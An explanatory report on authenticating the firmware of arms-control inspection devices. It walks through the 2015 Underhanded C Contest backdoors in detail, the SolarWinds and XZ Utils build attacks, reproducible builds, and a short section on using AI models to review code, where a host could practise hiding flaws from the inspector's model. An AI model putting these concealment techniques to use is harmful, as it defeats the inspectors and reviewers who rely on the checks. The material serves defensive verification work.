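# Verifying the firmware and software of inspection devices against compiler and toolchain backdoors

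## The parties, the device and the steps from source code to memory

Verification is how each side of an arms control agreement checks that the other keeps its promises. Some of it happens remotely, for example by satellite. The rest happens on site, where inspectors from one state visit a facility in another, measure an object, and compare the result with what its owner has declared. The state that owns the site or the object is the host, and the party checking its declarations is the inspector. In a treaty between two states, each side usually takes both roles at different times.

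Inspectors take measurements with instruments that run software. A host that wants to cheat may have built the instrument, stored it, or had unsupervised access to it. The inspector therefore needs reason to believe that the device runs only the program both sides agreed on. The same need would arise under some proposed AI agreements, which would rely on AI chips to report what they run.

Arms control specialists call the host's part of the problem certification and the inspector's part authentication. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe in its facilities and reveals no secrets outside the agreement. It defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the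 equipment is correct and complete, and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance. (In ordinary computer security, "authentication" means checking a user's identity.) Both processes amount to showing that the device has the agreed functions and no additional ones. Ruling out additional functions is much harder than confirming the agreed ones, because it requires proof that something is absent.

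### Who had the device last

It matters a good deal who supplied the device. Brotz calls a device "host-provided" if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, regardless of who bought it. A laptop that the host buys in an ordinary shop and has ready when the inspectors arrive is host-provided, however reputable the manufacturer.

The host is also likely to supply the equipment when the inspected object is sensitive, such as a warhead. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, expected this in most such cases, so that the host could protect its classified information. The inspector and the host would each like to examine the device privately just before the measurement, but only one of them can be the last to do so.

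*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes one way round this. The two sides develop the device jointly, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. If the host alters one of ten copies, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector will use it in the inspection. Altering all ten guarantees that the inspector uses an altered copy, but also that the inspector takes one home. The scheme works only if the inspector's laboratory can recognise the alteration, which is far from certain for software.

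### A detector that answers yes or no

Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A gamma-ray spectrum is a count of how many rays arrive at each energy, and it is distinctive enough to identify an object. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a Sandia device that compares an object's spectrum with a stored one, a technique called template matching. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) reports on the device's latest successor.

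A warhead's spectrum reveals details of its design, so the host will not let the inspector see the spectrum. An information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures, keeps the measurement inside the device and shows only a green or red light.

A simplified device of this kind, the yes-or-no detector, is enough to show where the difficulties lie. Its firmware holds a reference spectrum, measures the object in front of it for the same length of time, and computes how far the two differ. A suitable formula appears in Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, who use it to compare two spectra from one detector:

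D = (1/J) × Σ (pⱼ − rⱼ)² / (pⱼ + rⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the measured count in energy channel j, rⱼ is the reference count, and J is the number of channels (1,024 in their detector). Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same object never agree exactly. Dividing by the sum of the two counts allows for that scatter, so D is near 1 when the objects match. A channel with counts of 120 and 100 adds about 1.8 to the sum over channels, while one with 200 and 100 adds about 33. The detector shows green if D is below an agreed limit, say 1.2, and red otherwise.

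Suppose the firmware also contains an instruction to show green on the date of the inspection, whatever D is. This instruction is a hidden switch, which Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines as a feature that lets an adversary control the equipment so that it performs correctly during testing but gives altered results in actual use. The condition that activates the switch, here the date, is called the trigger. Tolk warns that performance testing will not detect hidden switches, and Kouzes and Fuller agree. Functional tests find equipment that is badly designed, badly made or broken, but a device with a hidden switch shows none of these faults during the test.

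In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) judged that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted system, in part because developers struggled to show that their devices had no hidden switches. Their prototype uses a 6502, an old processor with only about 4,200 transistors, whose designers never imagined its use in weapons inspections and had no reason to sabotage it.

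### From source code to running device

Programmers write the detector's program as source code, which people can read but a processor cannot run. A compiler, itself a program, translates the source code into an executable (or binary), a string of numbers that the processor takes as instructions. The compiler, assembler, linker, libraries and build scripts together make up the toolchain. Firmware is software that is stored in a device's own memory and starts and controls its hardware. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file so that any change to the file changes the hash, which lets two parties compare large files by comparing their hashes.

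The host can slip a hidden switch into the yes-or-no detector at any of six steps.

1. The agreed requirements. If the two sides never write down the limit on D, the host can choose one so loose that almost anything passes. Brotz wants requirements specific and complete enough that any function they do not describe counts as forbidden.
2. The source code. A programmer can write the switch into the text and dress it up as an ordinary mistake.
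3. The toolchain. The source code may be clean and the compiler corrupt, so that the switch first appears during translation. In the trusting-trust attack the compiler also passes this habit on to new copies of itself, and no source file shows a trace of it.
4. The executable. Someone can replace the finished file after an honest build.
5. The device's memory. The host can load something other than the agreed executable, or load a second program beside it, which is why inspectors want a hash of what the memory holds.
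6. The running hardware. The processor, or the electronics that feed it counts, can distort the result even though every byte in memory is right.

The inspector's aims follow the same steps. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation by Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, lists four: to confirm that the designs meet the requirements and do nothing else, that no intermediate step adds an unwanted function, that the built system is equivalent to the verified design, and that nothing alters the system while it operates. Brotz and colleagues expect processors to be the hardest part to verify because processors are likely to be the most complex.

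### Exact and functional comparison

Brotz treats authentication as a chain of comparisons. At each step, the inspector compares the new output with a reference they already trust, the output of the previous step. The comparison can take two forms.

In an exact comparison, the inspector compares the device's copy of a file with a trusted copy, called the golden copy, either in full or by hash. The check fails if even one bit differs. Done properly, the comparison leaves very little doubt, but it is possible only if a golden copy exists.

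If no reference output exists yet, or if the output can legitimately take several forms, the inspector has to make a functional comparison, checking whether the output has all the agreed functions and no others. Compiled software is the standard case, because two compilers without backdoors, or one compiler with two different settings, turn the same source into different executables. Functional comparison usually leaves some doubt, and Brotz concedes that in many cases the tools for it are still research projects or do not exist.

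Analysts first compare the detector's executable with its source code in a slow, functional check that they do once. If they are satisfied, that executable becomes the golden copy, and a quick exact comparison with it is enough before each later inspection. Any mistake in the slow check carries over into every quick one. If the golden copy contains a hidden switch, an exact match only confirms that the switch is still there. A host can instead build the whole device alone and present it finished. The inspector must then compare it directly with the requirements, which Brotz considers harder and less certain.

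Rebuilding the program can avoid part of the functional work. Kouzes and Fuller say that in any software evaluation, the inspector must build a duplicate executable from the supplied source, with the same compilers and build instructions, and then show that the installed code is identical to it. Without that proof, they argue, even a detailed examination of the source gives no assurance about the device. Because their procedure uses the original compilers, the duplicate will also contain any flaws those compilers introduce.

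Brotz proposes two measures for judging a functional comparison method, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faithful outputs that the method passes, and specificity is the share of altered outputs that it rejects. A positive result here means a match, whereas in a medical test it usually indicates a problem. Suppose a laboratory tries a method on 50 faithful executables and 40 that colleagues have secretly altered. If the method passes 48 of the faithful ones and rejects 36 of the altered ones, its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity is 90%.

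The reliability of a result also depends on how common cheating is. If 100 of 1,000 devices are altered, the method passes 864 of the 900 faithful devices and 10 of the altered ones. About 1% of the devices that pass are therefore altered, compared with 10% of all the devices tested. The method rejects 126 devices, and 36 of those, more than a quarter, belong to an honest host who faces an accusation.

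These figures hold in the field only if the altered devices there resemble those in the trial. A host that can get hold of the comparison tool will try alterations until one passes, and the 90% figure means little against such a host. Brotz notes that the nature of the modifications may affect the scores, and suggests that one organisation run blind tests on another's work. The people who prepare these tests should try to make alterations that the method misses.

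### What New START inspectors checked

Inspections under New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, relied very little on software. Inspectors used neutron detectors, mainly to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, Sandia designed the first generation of this equipment in the late 1980s.

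Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host's escort takes two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber and averages them. The threshold is that average plus four times its square root, rounded up. An object counts as non-nuclear if its own average is at or below the threshold. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the threshold is 140. The counter may do this calculation automatically, but the host can ask for it to be done by hand.

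An inspecting party that wanted to use its own detectors first gave the host a sample of each model, which the host had 30 days to accept or reject. When the detectors arrived at the point of entry, the host's experts had up to eight hours to examine them and could partly disassemble them, with the inspecting party present. The detectors then stayed in the country in tamper-proof containers. Before use, two background readings had to be within 30% of their average, as did two readings of a calibration source, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of its laboratory value. If the host supplied the detectors, the inspecting party received a sample and design documents, and could partly disassemble the detectors and seal their cases. The annex's software requirements for Russian detectors only list two operating modes and briefly describe what each does.

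Vavrek and colleagues describe the result as functional testing, with little or no anti-tamper testing of the counter's software. A counter that under-reported on one chosen day would have passed. Vavrek and colleagues also assume that a determined host can defeat most seals and locks undetected. If so, equipment that the inspector brought and left in storage becomes host-provided under Brotz's definition. The negotiators evidently accepted the risk for a simple counter whose readings both sides could see.

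None of this is in use today. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia prohibited them in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no binding successor. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement.

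A future treaty may well require direct measurements of warheads, for which the New START approach would not work. The spectrum is secret, so the inspector cannot redo the yes-or-no detector's calculation by hand, and everything the inspector learns has passed through the firmware. There is also much more software that could go wrong. Vavrek and colleagues point out that hashing the analysis program's source file will not detect tampering if the host has left that file alone and changed a setting that tells the program which library to load.

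Tolk recommends a mixture of measures, such as "blind buys", which are anonymous purchases of hardware and software, including compilers, so that an adversary does not know which copy to alter. The table compares the main checks and lists the rebuild and the compiler check separately.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the source code | The text has the agreed functions, and reviewers found no others | Well-disguised flaws; whether the device runs this source at all |
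| Rebuild and exact comparison | The executable comes from this source and this toolchain | Anything the toolchain itself inserts |
| Check of the compiler with an independent one | The compiler's executable matches its own source | Flaws in that source; the rest of the toolchain |
| Hash of device memory against a golden copy | The memory held the agreed firmware at that moment | A device that returns a false hash; memory outside the check; later changes |
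| Performance testing | Correct answers under test conditions | Hidden switches |
| Random selection and laboratory inspection | The sampled copies match the agreed design | Alterations to other copies; features the laboratory cannot recognise |
| Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures | Nobody has opened the device since the last check, if the seals hold | Whatever was inside before sealing |

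## Reviewing the source code for hidden behaviour

Later checks that only compare the device with the agreed source code would not detect a hidden switch in that code, so inspectors review the source code first.

### Tracing code to requirements

Reviewers begin with the written requirements. For the yes-or-no detector, the two sides might agree on five:

1. Count gamma rays in 1,024 energy channels for a fixed time.
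2. Read the stored reference spectrum.
3. Compute D from the two spectra.
4. Turn on the green light if D is below 1.2, and the red light otherwise.
5. Erase the measured spectrum.

The reviewers then go through the source code function by function and note which requirement each one serves. For example, a function that measures elapsed time serves the first requirement, but one that reads the calendar date serves none, so it is suspect. The simplest remedy is for the host to remove it, even if there is a good explanation for it.

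Inputs and outputs need the same treatment. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) wrote *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for equipment that Russia was to build for a plutonium store at Mayak. They warn that the length of a button press, the interval between two presses, a bar code or the weight of a canister could act as a trigger. They also want a single module to control the pass and fail lights, so that reviewers can search the source code electronically for any other use of those connections. In the yes-or-no detector, that search would find a second function able to turn on the green light.

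Tracing functions to requirements is a good way to find functions that should not be there. It is much less effective against a function that serves a requirement but gives the wrong answer in one rare case, and detecting such functions is most of the difficulty of the review.

*Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (White, 2006), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that a reviewer must understand both the application and the programming language deeply. Even an expert may fail if the comments are misleading or in a foreign language. White also argues that inspectors should not have to work to a tight deadline or only in the developer's presence, and that the developer should not know exactly which checks they will run. That last condition is hard to reconcile with a treaty, where the two sides usually negotiate the procedures in detail.

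### Rules that make code reviewable

US laboratories drew up rules for writing programs that are easier to review. The basic reason, according to *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), is that the cost and difficulty of authentication rise with the number of functions and the interactions between components, so an unneeded function is extremely expensive even if it is harmless. Kouzes and colleagues would accept an older, slower processor for the sake of simplicity, and they expect cost to rise faster than confidence, which can approach 100% but never reach it.

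Geelhood and colleagues turn this principle into specific rules. The host must hand over complete documentation: commented source code, the executable, an explanation of the algorithms, and the compilers, libraries and instructions needed to rebuild the program. A host that wants to alter results then has to leave some description or evidence of the change in the documentation. Omitting the source code may save a little money when buying the software, but the inspectors must then pay far more to work out what the executable does.

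If possible, the detector should have no operating system, so that its program starts directly when someone switches on the device. Geelhood and colleagues reject Microsoft Windows because it is too complex, has undocumented features and comes without source code. They think corruption of such a system would be essentially undetectable. They consider Linux better than MS-DOS without its source code, provided the host removes features such as networking. White notes that MS-DOS ran from a single 1.44 MB floppy disk, while a test version of Windows Vista needed 15 GB of disk space.

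Large libraries of ready-made functions raise a similar problem. A program may use only a small part of an input and output library, but that part is scattered through huge, interconnected source files. Geelhood and colleagues think that writing a few short functions for the task takes less work than reviewing the library. They also forbid unused code and variables, as well as self-modifying code, which would make the running program differ from the code reviewed. Fixed values, such as the limit of 1.2, should be impossible to change while the device is running.

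Reviewers benefit if the developers use only one compiler for each programming language, since the reviewers' work grows steeply with the number of compilers. But the source code should not depend on the peculiarities of any one compiler, because a developer could use them to build in a hidden switch. The program should also consist of separate modules, so that inspectors can take one out and run it on test data.

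The choice of language is less settled. White favours simple languages such as C over C++, which has many more features. In C++, for example, several functions can share a name, so a reader has to work out which one the program will use. White (2008), in *Tools for Authentication*, quotes a colleague who would choose C++ to hide the deception in a rigged voting machine. But C is also permissive, and the contest winner described below exploited the fact that a compiler will accept C programs whose parts do not fit together.

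### The 2015 Underhanded C Contest

In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent and readable but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 round concerned warhead inspections, and the organisers ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Scott Craver, 2016) describes the task and the judging.

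In a programming contest with a $1,000 prize, entrants wrote code for two imaginary countries that had agreed to dismantle warheads and inspect them with a detector that reveals only "yes" or "no". They had to write the function that compares a measured gamma-ray spectrum with a reference. The function had to work properly in general but, under some special condition that the host could arrange, answer "yes" even though the fissile material was missing. Entrants could not assume that the host had doctored the reference spectrum. The judges gave more points for short, readable code that used a common formula, and for flaws that a programmer could plausibly pass off as an honest mistake.

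About a third of the more than 40 entries relied on the same trick, which used NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results such as 0 divided by 0. A calculation that includes a NaN often produces another NaN, and any test of whether a NaN is above or below a limit comes out false.

The yes-or-no detector's formula is open to this trick. If a channel has no counts in either spectrum, its term is 0 divided by 0, and D becomes NaN. The result then depends on how the programmer wrote the last step. "Green if D is below 1.2, otherwise red" gives red, but "Red if D is 1.2 or more, otherwise green" gives green. The two instructions give the same result for every ordinary number, so a reviewer could easily miss the difference.

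The trick would probably fail if used this crudely, because an inspector who tried the device on an unrelated object might well see a false green. Experienced C programmers also look for unguarded divisions, so some entrants added guards that did not work. Michael Dunphy wrote a function that checks for invalid values and sets an error flag, but because of one missing character, it sets only its own temporary copy of the flag, and the error never reaches the main function.

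Philipp Klenze's entry made the trick much more realistic. It calculates the probability of each channel's count, which is a sensible way to compare counts of random events, but the calculation gives NaN ("not a number") when a count is high enough. Klenze estimates that the host needs a count of at least 1,686 in one channel and should aim for about 1,860 to be safe. The host could reach that count by putting a short-lived radioactive material with one strong peak, or an X-ray device, inside the fake.

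Craver calls flaws like Klenze's data-triggered, because the host sets them off by presenting an unusual object. The host sets off an environment-triggered flaw by changing something about the computer. For example, Stephen Oman's program divides each count by the length of the measurement, which it calculates from the clock. If the host turns the clock back during the scan, the length becomes negative, and so do all the counts. The program then checks only that certain ratios are not too large, so negative ratios always pass.

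The host triggers Ghislain Lemaur's entry by changing the owner of a log file to a user with a five-digit ID. This makes a log message slightly too long, and the excess overwrites memory that holds the exponent 2, used for squaring differences. The exponent becomes slightly more than 2, though the log still shows it as 2.0. Raising a negative number to that power gives NaN.

Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not rule out a host tampering with the computer during an inspection, given who has physical custody of the machines. The organisers still tended to prefer data-triggered flaws because these need no extra assumptions.

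The 2001 rules would remove many of the environmental triggers. A device without an operating system has no file owners to serve as a trigger, and any logging function that serves no requirement would have to be removed. Data-triggered flaws are harder to exclude with such rules, because the detector has to accept whatever spectrum the host's object produces.

### The winning entry

Linus Åkesson, a programmer from Lund in Sweden, won with a data-triggered flaw, and published the entry as Åkesson (2016), *Faking Fissile Material*. The program has 66 lines in three files. It first checks that the test object's total radiation is at least a set fraction of the reference's. It then smooths both spectra, takes the differences between neighbouring channels, and smooths them again so that the peaks stand out. Finally it treats each result as a list of numbers and computes their similarity:

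similarity = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

The similarity is 1 if the two patterns have the same shape and lower if they differ. Åkesson's documentation, written to look innocent, recommends counting 0.6 or higher as a match, and the program uses the same figure to check total radiation.

The flaw concerns the name of a type. In C, a type determines how many bytes a number occupies and how the processor reads them, and programmers can give types new names. One of the three files, match.h, is a header, a file of shared definitions that other files can include. It defines float_t as an 8-byte number. The standard mathematics header, math.h, also defines float_t, but usually as a 4-byte number.

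The main file includes match.h, so it stores the spectra as 8-byte numbers. The file that computes the similarity includes only math.h, apparently for its square root function, so it reads the same memory as 4-byte numbers. No file includes both headers, so the compiler never processes the two definitions together.

A small example of the effect uses four-channel spectra and omits the smoothing and differencing. The reference has counts of 512, 8, 128 and 8, and the fake has 8, 8, 8 and 512.

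| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, as the main file stores it | 512 | 8 | 128 | 8 |
| Fake, as the main file stores it | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| Reference, as the similarity file reads it | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Fake, as the similarity file reads it | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The main file calls for a comparison of four numbers. At 8 bytes each they take up 32 bytes, but the comparison treats them as 4-byte numbers and covers only 16, so it stops after the first two channels. It never checks the right half of the spectrum, which includes the fake's large peak of 512.

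Each remaining 8-byte number also turns into two numbers. One is 0, because the second half of the 8 bytes is all zeros for whole-number counts of this size. The other grows much more slowly than the original. Between 2 and 512, each doubling of the count adds only 0.25, so 8 becomes 2.5 and 512 becomes 4, which makes a 64-fold difference look like a 1.6-fold one.

The similarity is 0.03 with the correct numbers, which fails the fake, but 0.97 with the misread numbers. The fake also passes the check on total radiation, which uses the correct numbers, because its 536 counts are 82% of the reference's 656. The peak in the right half helps the host because it supplies enough radiation to pass this check and the similarity check ignores it.

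Reading either file alone does not reveal the flaw. The main file prepares the spectra properly and passes them on. The similarity file contains the textbook formula and would give correct answers for 4-byte numbers. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to notice that the similarity file does not include match.h and know that match.h and math.h define the same name differently. Tracing functions to requirements does not help either, because every function in the program has a legitimate purpose.

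Åkesson chose the details of the preprocessing with the flaw in mind, though it looks like ordinary signal processing. The smoothing averages 16 values at a time, and dividing by 16, a power of two, keeps the second half of each 8-byte number empty. The preprocessing also pushes the noise below zero. The flattening leaves little beyond the sign of each value, so the noise would otherwise obscure the positions of the peaks.

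Åkesson tested the attack on 1,000 artificial materials. For each, the forgery mixed 10% of the real material with 90% of a random one that had a strong peak on the right. Many of these crude forgeries failed to fool the detector, but a host can try forgeries privately and use the best one. One example that Åkesson shows would pass at any limit up to 0.72, above the recommended 0.6.

The flaw is also easy to pass off as a mistake, because a programmer could innocently choose a name that a standard header already uses. An inspector who finds such a flaw can insist on a correction before anyone uses the device, but will struggle to prove that the host intended to cheat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, which announced the result, noted that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms control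 code. The laboratory rules were only guidance, and Åkesson's short, single-purpose program follows much of their advice on source code.

### Compiler warnings and static analysis

Compilers report errors when code breaks the rules of the language, and can also warn about legal code that looks wrong. But they usually process one file at a time, and each of Åkesson's files is valid on its own, so the usual warnings would not reveal the flaw.

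The GCC compiler's optional "missing prototypes" warning would at least point to the problem. It reports any shared function that a file defines without first including a declaration of it, as Åkesson's similarity file does. The natural fix is to include match.h, and the compiler would then reject the file because it contains two conflicting definitions of float_t. For a program this small, reviewers could also paste all the source code into one file and compile that, which would produce the same error. Both checks take a few minutes at most, but reviewers have to think of doing them.

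Dunphy's broken guard is easier to catch because GCC's extra warnings include one for a parameter that a function sets but never uses.

Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and check for more than compilers do. The US Department of Energy originally developed ROSE to make large scientific programs run faster. White proposed extending it for arms control because it can analyse a whole program at once and is open source, so each project can add its own checks.

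Whole-program analysis is the right way to look for Åkesson's flaw. In 2006, nine years before the contest, White warned that no known compiler enforced the rule against conflicting definitions in different files. Reviewers reading the code could easily miss a violation, especially if they looked at the files one by one. White cites a working attack on C++ programs that exploited this gap with five files and fewer than 60 lines of code. A tool that merges all the files and compares every definition of each name would find that float_t was defined with two different sizes.

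It is less clear how ready ROSE was to do this. In a 2006 paper, White described ROSE as the first product to enforce the rule in C, but two years later White still listed detecting such violations among the next steps for using ROSE in authentication. By then the project had about 125 checkers, each of which searches for one bad practice, such as choosing between listed options with no instruction for any other case.

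ROSE can also perform slicing. A reviewer picks a variable at some point in the program, and a backward slice shows all the source code that could have influenced it. In the yes-or-no detector, a backward slice from the green light would include the calendar date if the date had any effect on the result. White's example of such a switch is a program that passes the third container measured every Friday. White argues that reviewers have to trace how time affects the program to find it.

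Slicing would do little against Åkesson's entry, since everything that influences the answer is supposed to influence it. Tools that look for code that never runs in normal use would not help, because all of the entry's code runs every time. A check for reads past the end of an array would not help either, because the code in the similarity file reads too little memory.

### Formal proof

Static analysis looks for known kinds of mistakes. Formal methods can go further and prove that a program meets a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. For the yes-or-no detector, the specification might require that the green light come on if and only if D is below 1.2, for every possible pair of spectra. A proof covers all the inputs, including strange ones that a tester might not think to try.

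Proving this usually means stating, for each function, what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A proof tool then checks that whenever the first condition holds, the code ensures the second. For the detector, the tool would have to prove that the program never divides by zero. The proof would fail because a channel can have no counts in either spectrum. The developers would then have to decide how the program should handle such channels, so the division could no longer produce NaN.

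Evans (2015), in *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers*, describes one use of formal methods for this purpose. The work came out of a joint British-Norwegian project on technology for monitoring future agreements. Evans cites a book on SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that is designed for this sort of analysis. Ada compilers check that types agree across files, so a programmer who made Åkesson's mistake in ordinary Ada would get an error message without needing a proof.

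In C, a proof can miss the flaw if analysts verify each file separately. They could prove that the similarity file is correct for 4-byte numbers, and that the main file is correct provided the similarity function works on 8-byte numbers. Both proofs would be sound, but the program would still accept the fake. An attempt to prove the whole program correct would fail, because the similarity function does not meet the condition that the main file relies on. Inspectors should therefore ask whether a proof covers the connections between files.

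Effort is the other limit. *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory project to find formal methods suited to arms control devices. The team surveyed the available tools in the first year and tried a selection of them in the second on source code typical of radiation detectors. Whyatt and colleagues write that quick and easy methods generally give less confidence than those that take more time and work. The project aims to find out whether any tool offers high confidence without being too burdensome to use.

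A proof also shifts some of the reviewing from the code to the specification. Someone has to translate the agreed requirements into mathematics, and a mistake there makes the proof worthless. In a large program, the important properties may be spread over many small conditions, and it can be hard to tell whether together they express what the treaty partners meant. The specification for a simple detector is short enough for both sides to read closely, which is probably the best argument for trying formal proof on such a device. Even then, the proof covers only the source code, and the executable may differ unless someone has also proved the compiler correct.

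### AI review

AI models can read all the files of a small program together and explain what each part does, which makes them a useful supplement to human review. AI review is another method of functional comparison, so the inspector needs to know its sensitivity and specificity.

Rates measured on ordinary software would be a poor guide to either, because most known flaws are accidents, whereas a host would choose a flaw that reviewers tend to miss. The contest entries are closer to what an inspector faces, but they have been public since 2016. Åkesson's program and its explanation may be in a model's training data, so the model could recognise that flaw without being able to find a new one like it. A fair test needs programs with newly written flaws, mixed with clean programs of the same kind.

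False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. If a model wrongly flags 2% of functions, a program with 500 clean functions will produce ten false alarms, each of which the host must answer. Inspectors can tolerate this before an agreement takes effect, when there is time to rewrite any function that looks odd. False alarms would be a much bigger problem during an inspection, when an alarm may amount to an accusation.

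A host that has a copy of the inspector's model can practise hiding behaviour from it. Inspectors could use several models and keep secret which ones, in line with White's advice. They could also keep the source code and review it again whenever a better model appears. White wanted agreements to preserve a similar right to re-test software as new tools became available.

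## Rebuilding the program and comparing it bit for bit

Even if the reviewers find nothing wrong in the yes-or-no detector's source code, the host may have compiled a different version for the device. The inspector therefore compiles the reviewed source code and checks that the result is identical to the delivered executable, as Kouzes and Fuller recommended.

The comparison works only if honest builds of the same source produce the same file, and often they do not. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) gives the usual definition of a reproducible build: with fixed versions of the source code and everything used to build it, every build produces bit-for-bit identical files, whatever the environment. The non-profit project that popularised the idea began in 2014 with the aim of making all of Debian, a large free operating system based on Linux, reproducible. Two treaty parties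 can accept a slightly weaker standard because they can also agree on the build environment.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In 2020, attackers got into several branches of the US government through Orion, a network management product from the company SolarWinds. They had broken into the company's build system. Whenever the system began to compile Orion, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. Reviewing the company's stored source code would not have revealed the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the product as genuine and sent it to customers as an update.

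Rebuilding Orion from the same source on a computer the attackers did not control would have produced an executable without the backdoor. Someone would still have had to notice the difference, which is easy only if untampered builds normally match. Customers could not do the rebuild themselves because they did not have Orion's source code.

The change to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, was made at an earlier stage. Its developers published the source code in two forms, a public repository that records every change and a release archive for each version. Linux distributions usually built from the archive. In February and March 2024, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan published two archives with a build script that was not in the repository. During the build, the script extracted machine code from files disguised as test data and added it to the compression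 library. On affected systems, the holder of a secret key could run commands through the remote login service.

Rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. The repository contained the disguised test files but not the script needed to activate them, so rebuilding from it would have given a clean library. The script also acted only in certain builds of Linux packages for 64-bit PC processors, so a programmer who compiled the archive another way would have seen nothing odd.

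Archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons, such as extra files that developers generate for convenience, and this makes a malicious addition easier to miss. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project's monthly report for July, summarises a study by Yan Li and colleagues of 2,984 popular Python packages. For 15% of them, the usual method of using the version label to find the matching source in the repository failed. Debian now has a service called debaudit that checks whether its source packages are faithful, according to a report reposted on longform.social.

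The two sides in an inspection can avoid the XZ problem by building from exactly the files that the reviewers read. They should also be suspicious of any file in the build that people cannot read, including test data.

### A procedure for two distrustful parties

A joint rebuild could run as follows.

1. Both sides assemble every file that the build reads, including scripts and settings, and record a hash of the whole set.
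2. They agree on the toolchain and the exact build commands, and record a hash of each tool.
3. Each side builds the program on its own computers, which it has bought independently and keeps off any network.
4. Each side computes the hash of its executable and picks a long random number. It then hashes its own name, the random number and the executable's hash together, and sends the result to the other side. This message is a commitment.
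5. Once both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its random number and its executable's hash. The other side recomputes the commitment to check that nothing has changed.
6. If the executables' hashes match, the executable becomes the golden copy. If they differ, the two sides exchange the complete executables and look for the cause.

Without commitments, the side that answered second could skip the build and repeat the hash it had just received, and the hashes would match even though only one side had built the program. Without the random number, a host that had prepared both a clean and an altered executable could compute the commitment for each and see which one matched the inspector's. Including the name stops a side from sending back the other's commitment and, later, the other's random number.

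The inspector's main protection is still their own build, which they can compare with the device whatever the host announces. The exchange mainly helps to settle disputes, because a host that has committed to a hash cannot later change it to match the inspector's.

Debian already keeps the kind of records needed in the second step. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe its .buildinfo files, which list the exact source version, the version of every tool and library the build required, and the hashes of the resulting packages. Anyone can use the list to reconstruct the environment and repeat the build. But a host could supply an altered compiler with the correct version number, so treaty partners should hash the tools as well as list their versions.

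Build settings need the same care. Memfault's tutorial *Reproducible Firmware Builds* describes a programmer who, while tidying up, reorders the list of folders that the compiler searches. Two of the folders contain a file called config.h, and the two files set the same constant to different values. The new order changes the constant from 1 to 100, although the C code is unchanged. If the yes-or-no detector had two such files, with limits on D of 1.2 and 12, the folder order could determine whether a fake passed.

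With only two builders, a mismatch does not show which of them is at fault, so more builders would help. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported on a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only if a chosen number of independent rebuilders have confirmed it. Under a treaty with many members, several of them could rebuild the detector's firmware, provided the host was willing to share the source code that widely.

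### Why honest builds differ

Most of the causes in the table come from Lamb and Zacchiroli, who found that each has a fairly simple cure.

| Cause | How it changes the result | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The source code or a tool inserts the date or time of the build | Leave the date out, or fix its value |
| File paths | The compiler records the folder that holds the source code | Use relative paths, or have the compiler replace the start of each path |
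| File order | The computer lists files in an arbitrary order, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list |
| Locale and time zone | Regional settings affect sorting, dates and the language of messages that end up in the output | Use the same settings in every build |
| Parallel scheduling | Several tasks run at once, and the build stores their results as they finish | Put the results in a fixed order |
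| Random seeds | A tool generates random identifiers or goes through a list in random order | Fix the seed, or sort the list |
| Unused memory | Gaps between pieces of data contain whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |
| Archive records | A packaging tool stores each file's owner and time of last change | Use fixed values |
| Embedded signatures | The developer signs the file with a key that nobody else has | Keep the signature in a separate file |

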